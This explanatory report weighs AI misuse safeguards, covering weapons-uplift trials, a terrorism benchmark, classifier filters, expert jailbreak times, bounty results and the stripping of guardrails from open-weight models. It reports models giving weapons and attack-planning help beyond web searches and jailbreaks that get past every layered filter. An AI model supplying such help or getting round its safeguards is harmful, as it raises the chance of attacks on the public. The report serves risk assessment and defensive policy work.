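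Developers have also run trials in which people write a plan for obtaining a weapon without carrying it out. According to iG's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), Anthropic found no evidence in 2024 that Claude helped people with basic biological procedures. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those who had only the internet. Anthropic then put stricter safeguards on the model.

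The developer Reflection ran a similar trial with a different baseline. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test of whether its new model, Beam, helped novices with a plan more than the existing open-weight model Kimi K3 did. The test therefore does not show how much either model helps beyond what novices could find on the internet. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

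A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), similarly concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. If laboratory work is what holds novices back in biology, that barrier would not protect computer networks, because cyberattacks have no physical stage.

### Developers' findings about stronger users

Anthropic sorts the chemical and biological capabilities of its models by two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new type of weapon without the scarce world-class experts the team would otherwise need.

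In June 2026 Anthropic applied these thresholds to Mythos 5, which it supplies only to vetted partners. Fable 5, which it released to the public, has the same weights with extra classifiers around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, partly as a precaution, since the company says it would do so by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The company judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It made the same two judgements about Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September.

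The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that people without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce such plans. But every team used Mythos 5, so the exercise had no control group. With only three teams on each side, luck could also have produced the ranking even if the specialists still had an edge.

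But in other tests, five teams used the model to devise catastrophic biological scenarios, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. Reviewers found the model too optimistic and poor at coming up with original ideas. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work.

In the chemical tests, the model gave more help to users with more expertise. This is a problem for defenders of guardrails, because the people who benefit most are also the best at disguising what they want. A state could even bypass the guardrails by stealing the weights. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities, though it did not believe states were making this a priority.

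OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its own safety framework. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of its earlier public model Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Rescorla considers models very effective at finding and exploiting such flaws, and thinks the situation currently favours attackers.

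The companies make these threshold judgements themselves, and they have reasons to err in either direction. Calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful, which is good publicity, but finding that it has crossed a threshold can mean stricter safeguards and fewer customers. Anthropic, however, brought in outside testers and published many of its model's failures.

In July 2026 the British and American AI institutes assessed Kimi K3 on a test attack with 32 steps. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. The test measures capability but not how much the model adds to what criminals can already do.

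### Terrorism outside the official tests

The same CTC Sentinel article is mainly about harms that these tests leave out. Its author, Adam Hadley, runs Tech Against Terrorism, which has built its own benchmark of how models respond to terrorists. The US government's agreements with AI companies provide for tests on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and Hadley objects that officials assume terrorism will fall under one of these headings. Much of what terrorist groups do, such as planning, avoiding detection and recruiting, falls under none of them.

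Hadley's team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the team's list. Each prompt was a single question, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The team worded each question in three ways, stating a harmful purpose, a harmless one or none.

About a third of the responses gave more practical help with building weapons or preparing mass killings than an ordinary web search would. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. When the team presented the same request as research, the compliance rate rose from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations.

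Hadley also tried to answer the objection that terrorists can find everything with a search engine. His team ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person would find in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. Of the 27 models, 15 produced at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the team had found online.

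He calls all his figures lower bounds, because real users rephrase and persist. That is reasonable for how often models comply, but not necessarily for how much terrorists gain, because the benchmark measures uplift in information and the formula requires uplift in the chance that an attack succeeds. The sample is also a poor guide to what users of the leading hosted services would encounter. Claude was among the safest models tested, but most of the sample was open-weight, including two models deliberately stripped of guardrails.

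Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that terrorists use AI, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it. Hadley largely agrees with researchers who expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, but he thinks many small nudges over a long conversation can add up for someone who is radicalising alone. Many of the resulting attacks would be too small to count as serious misuse, so a guardrail that prevented them would have a benefit that is overlooked in the debate about catastrophic weapons.

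### Testing the dilemma

The claim that models give little uplift is most plausible for novices who must work in a laboratory. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that today's chatbots have had a "relatively limited" net effect on biological risk, according to a September 2026 summary on enikos.gr. The claim is much less plausible for work done on a computer, and Anthropic rejects it for well-resourced groups.

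A guardrail can still have serious harm to prevent when uplift is low. In the earlier invented example, the well-resourced groups had an uplift of only 0.02 but accounted for most of the harm because each success was so destructive. A critic who relies on low uplift therefore also has to show that few people try or that a successful attack would do limited damage.

Critics have a better case against heavy guardrails on weaker models. Anthropic believes, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, so strict biology filters on such a model would presumably prevent little harm.

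If uplift is high, the critic is right that an imperfect guardrail is not enough, but it also prevents more harm than it would on a weaker model. Suppose a filter stops half of all attempts and nobody it blocks finds a substitute. At an uplift of 0.02, it prevents one additional success in every 100 attempts, and at an uplift of 0.20, it prevents ten. In the second case, another ten still get through, which is a reason to strengthen the filter or withhold the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that, before giving the public wide access, developers should either show that their models do not make dangerous biology easier or adopt much stronger guardrails. Anthropic took a middle course with Fable 5, launching it with almost all biology queries blocked.

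An imperfect guardrail can also be useful as one barrier among several. RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, and recommends combining access restrictions with checks on who buys the ingredients, detection of misuse, and deterrence. If a filter misses 30% of attackers and a supplier's checks miss 30% of those who get through, only 9% get past both. This assumes that the two barriers fail independently, which is a fair assumption for a novice but a poor one for a state-backed group, since a group that can deceive a filter may well have its own source of materials.

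## Refusals and filters on hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can put several checks between a harmful request and a useful answer. Critics are right that people get past them. In tests, this has taken from ten minutes to about a hundred hours, depending on the model, the subject and who is trying.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a user asks a hosted model how to purify a restricted chemical. A well-defended service handles the request in roughly this order.

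1. An input classifier reads the request and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. If the estimate is above a threshold that the developer has chosen, the system blocks the request.
2. If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse, because the developer trained it to.
3. If the model begins to answer, an output classifier scores the text as it appears, and the system cuts the answer off if the score rises too high.
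4. After a block, the user sees a refusal or gets an answer from a weaker model. When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's Fable 5, the system tells the user and sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8.
5. Later, the developer can search its logs for suspicious patterns, pass them to a human reviewer, close the account or, in severe cases, inform the police.

Each check has its own weakness. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that refusal training changes how a model behaves without removing what it can do, so a cleverly worded request can still draw out dangerous knowledge. A prompt that persuades the model to answer will not necessarily get past a classifier, but running one on every request costs money and slows the service down. Human reviewers are better at ambiguous cases, but they are slow and have to read other people's conversations. Searching the logs can find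 patterns that the live checks missed, but only after the user has the answer, so it is more useful against someone who needs months of help than against someone who needs a single reply.

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model makes sense only if that model would add little to what an attacker could already do. If so, the developer can make its filter stricter, because a legitimate user who trips it still gets an answer from the weaker model. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

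### Anthropic's safety margin

Wherever a developer sets a classifier's threshold, some harmful requests will fall below it and some harmless ones above it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin, and says Fable 5's is much larger than that of any model it had launched before.

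The margin is meant to absorb the classifier's mistakes and make jailbreaks less effective. Suppose each request has a true danger score from 0 to 100, serious harm begins at 70, and the filter blocks any request that appears to score 40 or more. A jailbreak that makes every request look 15 points safer would get a request scoring 54 through, but that request would do no serious harm. To get a request scoring 70 through, the attacker would need to make it look more than 30 points safer.

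Cybersecurity requests are hard to place on any such scale, because the same request may come from an attacker or from someone a company has hired to test its security. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have, which is seldom clear from the text of a request. It currently blocks the riskier kinds of security work on Fable 5 for everyone, and expects to do so until it can better limit them to users it knows are legitimate.

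Anthropic distinguishes between universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours, narrow ones, which unlock a single dangerous behaviour, and minor ones. Minor jailbreaks get into the safety margin, or sometimes the ambiguous territory beyond it, without reaching the behaviour the filter is meant to stop. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic said that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far was minor, including the one by Amazon researchers that had led the US government to restrict the model.

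The company that makes these judgements also sells the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The industry has no agreed standard that outsiders could use to settle such a dispute. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone else could find it. The comparison with existing tools is a marginal-risk test, so it has the same problem of a shifting baseline.

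Developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they picture the attacker as a novice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reason that a novice trying to make a weapon cannot check a model's advice and needs help at nearly every step, so he must get reliable, detailed answers to almost all of his questions. A jailbreak that works for one question in a hundred would not be enough for him.

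When Anthropic published its first results, the programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by this choice of target. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the forbidden questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. His objection is strongest for users whom Sharma and colleagues were not considering, such as a state laboratory that lacks one specialist. Such a laboratory may need only a few answers, and a narrow jailbreak could supply them. A developer's report of no universal jailbreaks therefore helps readers judge the risk from novices but reveals little about the risk from well-resourced groups.

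Anthropic has also changed how much its classifiers block. After the Amazon report, it trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5 had launched with nearly everything on biology blocked, and Anthropic retrained that classifier to let through many more benign questions. The company says it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful questions and research that could be used for either purpose. A test result for a hosted model's guardrails therefore applies to the version tested, which may not be the version in use a month later.

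### The case that filters cannot work

Sander Schulhoff makes the critics' argument most bluntly in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He runs HackAPrompt, a competition that has collected more than 600,000 attempts to trick language models. He estimates that the number of possible prompts to a model such as GPT-5 is a one followed by a million zeros. Nobody could test a filter against more than a tiny fraction of them, so a vendor's claim to stop 99% of attacks depends entirely on which attacks the vendor tried.

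Schulhoff says vendors usually test their filters against a fixed list of attacks written for other systems. A fair test lets attackers study the filter and adjust. He ran such tests with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, using both people and automated tools, and found that every defence they tested broke far more often than its makers had reported. He also doubts that fixes to a model last the way fixes to ordinary software bugs do.

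An attacker also needs only one version of a request to work and can keep trying, so the defender has to stop every version. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and someone who tries 500 times has a 99% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice 500 of them, but a filter can block most attempts and still stop few attackers.

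Developers concede much of this. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Rescorla describes an arms race between developers and researchers, and thinks it will not soon settle into a state where jailbreaking is hard, if it ever does.

The argument from the number of prompts is weaker than it seems, however, because an attacker can't search them all either. Banks employ clerks even though nobody can list every story that might fool one. The bank cares how long an impostor needs to find a story that works and what happens to him when he fails. Schulhoff replies that effort does not put people off, because contestants in his live competitions kept going even when a guardrail slowed them down. But they had entered a contest to break guardrails and lost nothing by failing, so they resemble a committed attacker far more than someone who types a dangerous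 question on impulse.

Much of Schulhoff's case also concerns a different product, the filters that security firms sell to businesses for their own chatbots. He considers these pointless because a user who wants harmful information can go straight to the underlying model, and he says that only the laboratory that built the model can prevent this. He grants as well that it is easier to stop a model from ever discussing weapons than to control an agent that should send emails in some circumstances and not in others. Both concessions favour the guardrails at issue here. (Schulhoff sells courses and attack testing, so he has a commercial interest too, though not in flattering filters.)

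### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks the safeguards of leading models by arrangement with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

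The same document contains the best-known evidence on the other side. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and timed how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes, because an already public attack worked on it. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It measured how often the model complied, and cautions that this may be a poor guide to risk because a compliant answer can still be wrong or too hard for a novice to understand.

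Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes but still less than a working day. At an invented rate of $200 an hour, an expert's time would cost $1,400, which a state or a criminal gang could easily afford. The barrier for such a group is finding an expert willing to help. A novice working alone has no expert to hire, and may well give up if AISI is right about how much longer he would take.

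The improvement was also very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Xander Davies said that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI found that basic jailbreaks anyone could look up still worked on some systems, and that even within a protected subject a model sometimes answered a malicious request without a jailbreak. So the strongest figures apply to a few companies' defences against a few catastrophic uses. They are weak evidence of protection against fraud, harassment or other everyday misuse, for which the same model may have only its trained refusals.

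AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains in resistance mainly to companies' work on classifiers and additional training. This complicates the charge of security theatre, since a developer that gets ten minutes of protection in one subject and five hours in another has evidently chosen where to put its effort. A critic can fairly ask why a company advertises the five hours when the ten minutes apply to most of the ways people might misuse the model.

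Results from 2026 suggest that experts still need hours rather than weeks to develop a universal jailbreak. AISI took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including long agentic tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. The security vendor Penligent says OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 records that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and that some of these jailbreaks took hours to develop. OpenAI said it had dealt with the specific attacks reported to it, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

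These times do not form a trend, because they come from different models and subjects, and AISI's attackers had two more years of practice by the end. Davies says his team's attacks become more sophisticated whenever defenders improve, and he thinks the field is a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. In February 2026 AISI announced that it had automated part of the work with a method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If criminals developed something similar, the number of expert hours a jailbreak takes would be much less reassuring.

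### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Anthropic has published more detail about its filters than its competitors have, and its results show that a filter can improve substantially but that the improvement is hard to measure. The company writes a list of rules in plain English, which it calls a constitution, for what the filter should allow and block. For example, the rules allow explaining school chemistry but not scaling up the production of a restricted chemical. A language model then generates thousands of example conversations, both allowed and prohibited, in many styles and languages, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, the company can amend the rules and generate new examples.

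Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. Testers had to find a single jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). No valid attack got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, nobody got more than six questions answered.

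The prototype was too strict to be practical and refused far more harmless requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more usable filter. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, they tested it automatically on 10,000 jailbreak prompts that Anthropic had generated, some of them designed to beat classifiers. Claude's trained refusals alone stopped 14% of the prompts, and adding the filter raised this to more than 95%. The filter also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary users' requests, or about one in 260.

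The 95% figure comes from 10,000 prompts that could not adapt to the filter, which is the kind of test Schulhoff distrusts. The human test is better evidence, but later attempts contradicted its result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that a bounty programme produced one universal jailbreak of the first generation. The company's continued testing produced more.

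Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report those later tests and a redesigned filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The new filter starts with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute these numbers anyway. It sends suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores. When Anthropic ran the filter on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one request in 2,000.

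Anthropic describes this as an 87% fall from the original filter's 0.38%, but that comparison overstates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a first-generation design, built for their own comparison, which refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. The redesign cut computation by more, to 3.5% of what the earlier design used.

Testers attacked four designs, trying to get answers to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and as universal if it produced answers to all eight in that much detail.

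| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The testers estimated that the four universal jailbreaks of the first-generation design took an average of 27 hours each, and that the one that beat the single classifier took 100 hours. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final design exposed only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

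The ranking rests on very small counts. If the final design had been as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The data show no reliable difference between the final design and the two intermediate ones. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but one tester may submit thousands of variations on a single idea, so the real uncertainty is greater. The questions and the rewards also changed partway through.

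Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers in sequence, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A zero in the last column therefore means that the bounty hunters found nothing in the time they had.

This also affects Anthropic's June 2026 claim that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that the hours came from an external bounty programme, and that separate outside testers found no critical bypass either. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours means that rate is unlikely to be higher than about one per 330 hours of similar work. That would be a considerable obstacle for one person working alone, but less of one for an organised team, since ten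 people can put in 330 hours in a week. Bounty hunters also achieve less per hour than AISI's specialists, who beat another company's filter in six hours.

Getting past a filter can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks of the first-generation filter to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on graduate-level science. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A model this inaccurate would badly serve a novice who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between 32% and 49% worried the researchers, because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less. AISI's universal jailbreaks lost very little accuracy, so defenders may benefit from degraded answers but cannot rely on them.

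### Whether the layers fail together

Developers respond to the criticism that each check misses some harmful requests by pointing out that an attacker has to get past all of them. How much this helps depends on how often the checks miss the same requests. Suppose a service has three layers, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three. But if all three miss exactly the same requests, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

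Layering helps much less when even a small share of requests can defeat every layer. Suppose that 5% of harmful requests use a jailbreak that defeats all three layers, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests overall, it must miss about 5.3% of those without the jailbreak. Only about 0.01% of all harmful requests then get past all three layers without the jailbreak. In total, about 5% get through, nearly all of them because of the jailbreak. That is fifty times the 0.1% expected if the layers were fully independent. Adding a fourth layer that the same jailbreak defeats would hardly change the total.

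Cunningham and colleagues have some direct evidence on how far failures coincide. They ran a probe and two ordinary classifiers of different sizes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Layers that work in different ways therefore fail more independently, even when a company has trained them on the same material, as here. However, the people who devised these attacks had not been trying to beat the probe.

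An attacker who adapts will look for requests that all the layers miss. AISI's universal jailbreaks are evidence that such requests exist, since each one got past all the refusals and filters the developer had installed. Against skilled attackers, the layers are therefore much closer to failing together than to failing independently. When a casual user rewords a question a few times and stops, the failures probably have different causes, so extra layers should help a good deal, though nobody has published the miss rates that would confirm this.

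Layers can also fail because of how a developer connects them. In the first bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a short while after the classifier had correctly flagged it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, because parts that work properly alone can still leave a gap when combined.

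The last of the five steps is probably the most independent of the others. A jailbreak that gets past every live filter still leaves a record, and an investigator who reads it a week later does so under different conditions. Anthropic includes such retrospective analysis among Fable 5's defences, but neither the bounty hunters nor AISI's experts risked being pursued for their jailbreaks. Their times therefore measure how long it takes to get past the filters and exclude any deterrence from the risk of being caught.

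### What a delay is worth

AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can delay dangerous capabilities from becoming cheap and easy to obtain, though it does not claim they will prevent all misuse. During this delay, which researchers sometimes call an adaptation buffer, defenders can use the capabilities themselves, governments can tighten the rules, and institutions can prepare.

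The argument answers the criticism that every filter is eventually broken, because it gives filters a purpose they can serve without being unbeatable. But defenders have to use the extra time, or the filter only postpones the harm. If a software company hears that a new model can find flaws in its products and repairs them before attackers get similar help, the filter has prevented harm even if someone jailbreaks the model a year later.

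The filter only partly determines how long the buffer lasts. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given level of capability has historically fallen quickly, so more and more developers can reach that level, including some that install weak safeguards or none.

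## Open-weight models as a way around safeguards

A malicious user who cannot get past the filters on a hosted model can instead download an open-weight model and run it without a developer monitoring its use. This is the strongest case for substitution, because a critic can accept that hosted filters work and still conclude that they prevent little. The case depends on whether the downloaded model is good enough for the planned attack and whether the user can afford to run it.

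### Why safeguards do not survive a download

Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of a model can leave out the filters, but refusals are in the weights. Rescorla explains that developers put them there by fine-tuning, a later stage of training, after the model has absorbed most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning teaches the model when to decline but leaves that knowledge in place, so someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Rescorla says this is relatively straightforward with current models and reduces their ability only a little.

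Most people who want an altered model can skip that work because others have already published one. In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used a freely available program to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to their report in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The tests also included an altered version of Google's Gemma 3. Google replied that the technique was a known challenge for all open models and that it evaluates its own rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not publish models it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

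Neither reply disputes that the guardrails can be removed. Both rely on the developer's judgement that the model is not too dangerous without them, so the main safeguard is the assessment before release. The journalists' test could not check that judgement, because it measured whether altered models would answer, not how much the answers would help an attacker. The program's creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. He has an interest in reporting a large number, and many of those users may only have been tired of having harmless requests refused.

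Nobody can recall published weights, and Rescorla adds that techniques for removing safeguards keep improving, so a model that seems safe at release may not stay safe. He also expects dangerous biological and chemical capabilities to matter more as automated laboratories become common, and a model published today will still be available then. A developer therefore has to judge what people may learn to do with the weights years later.

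Rescorla concludes that restricting open-weight models would do little against illicit users, who can already get capable models and would ignore a ban that applied only in some countries. This conclusion is sound for attackers who can manage with the models already available, but less persuasive for those who need more capable ones.

### How far behind the substitute is

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is lenient, since an open-weight model counts as caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of simulated resamplings of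 the scores. If the test required a higher estimated score, the average lag would be six months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, covers only cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a hosted model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Overall, it estimates that leading open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025.

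Three later estimates address how far behind open-weight models are. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one by Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Epoch AI published the second, by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The third is by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

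| Source | Date (2026) | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | July | Cyber tasks, two Chinese models | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | Time taken to reach earlier leading scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

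The methods differ too much for these figures to show whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag had narrowed, but Epoch AI's figure of four months was slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025.

The true lag may also be longer than public benchmarks indicate. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and that the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run one such private test, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which may not run them as well as the developer would.

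When models improve quickly, a few months can make a large difference in ability. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponded to about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in the joint British and American test described earlier, Kimi K3 set a new high for open-weight models at offensive cyber tasks but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. CAISI, the American institute, had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2.

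Developers' own scores can give a different impression. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August that its new GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find such flaws. Two months later, Barry put it six to seven months behind on a broader index.

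The cyber figures cannot be applied to biology. AISI says its results support no inference about other capabilities, and training a model hard on hacking does not teach it virology. It is therefore unclear how far open-weight models trail at helping someone make a pathogen, although this is the misuse that the strictest hosted filters are meant to prevent.

The lag matters to a blocked attacker only if the older model cannot do the job. RedMonk's analysts make a similar argument about business use, according to the Japanese site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. They argue that businesses need only a model that is good enough, and that open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026. A gang that writes fraudulent emails probably had a good enough model much earlier, so a filter on the newest hosted model does little to hinder it. The filter can still stop attacks that only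 the newest models make possible, until an open-weight model catches up. Newer hosted models then make new attacks possible, so guardrails always protect against a limited and changing set of tasks.

In Commey's simulation, where the average wait is just over a year, 61% of sophisticated adversaries have an adequate replacement within a year. If the average wait were six months, about 86% would.

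### The cost of running a downloaded model

Defenders reply that people who have a model's weights may not be able to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that the files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one widely used program for running models calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have it cannot run it.

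An attacker who lacks the hardware to run an open-weight model can rent it or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices would stop almost nobody. The company providing the service could look for suspicious requests or close the account, though it may have little reason to.

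Someone who wants complete privacy has to run the model on their own machine and accept a weaker one. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models from at most a year earlier. A lone attacker at home may therefore be closer to a year behind the leading models than four months.

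GLM-5.3 comes in a smaller version called Flash. *a year to fix security*, a post on a programmer's blog, argues that almost anyone with some savings can run Flash day and night. The post also says attackers could automate attacks with hardly any human involvement, but this is one programmer's assessment, not a test result.

An attacker also needs little skill to get past the safeguards. AISI's testers found few safeguards in the models they examined and easily overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without objection. At least for cyberattacks, removing the guardrails is often unnecessary because the developer has included hardly any.

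### What a few months are worth

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June 2026, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren argued that these advances had settled the dispute over restricting Anthropic's Mythos (Uren, 2026). He agreed with a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, which he took to mean that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. The wide margin in the later test of Kimi K3 suggests that his conclusion was premature, though perhaps only by months.

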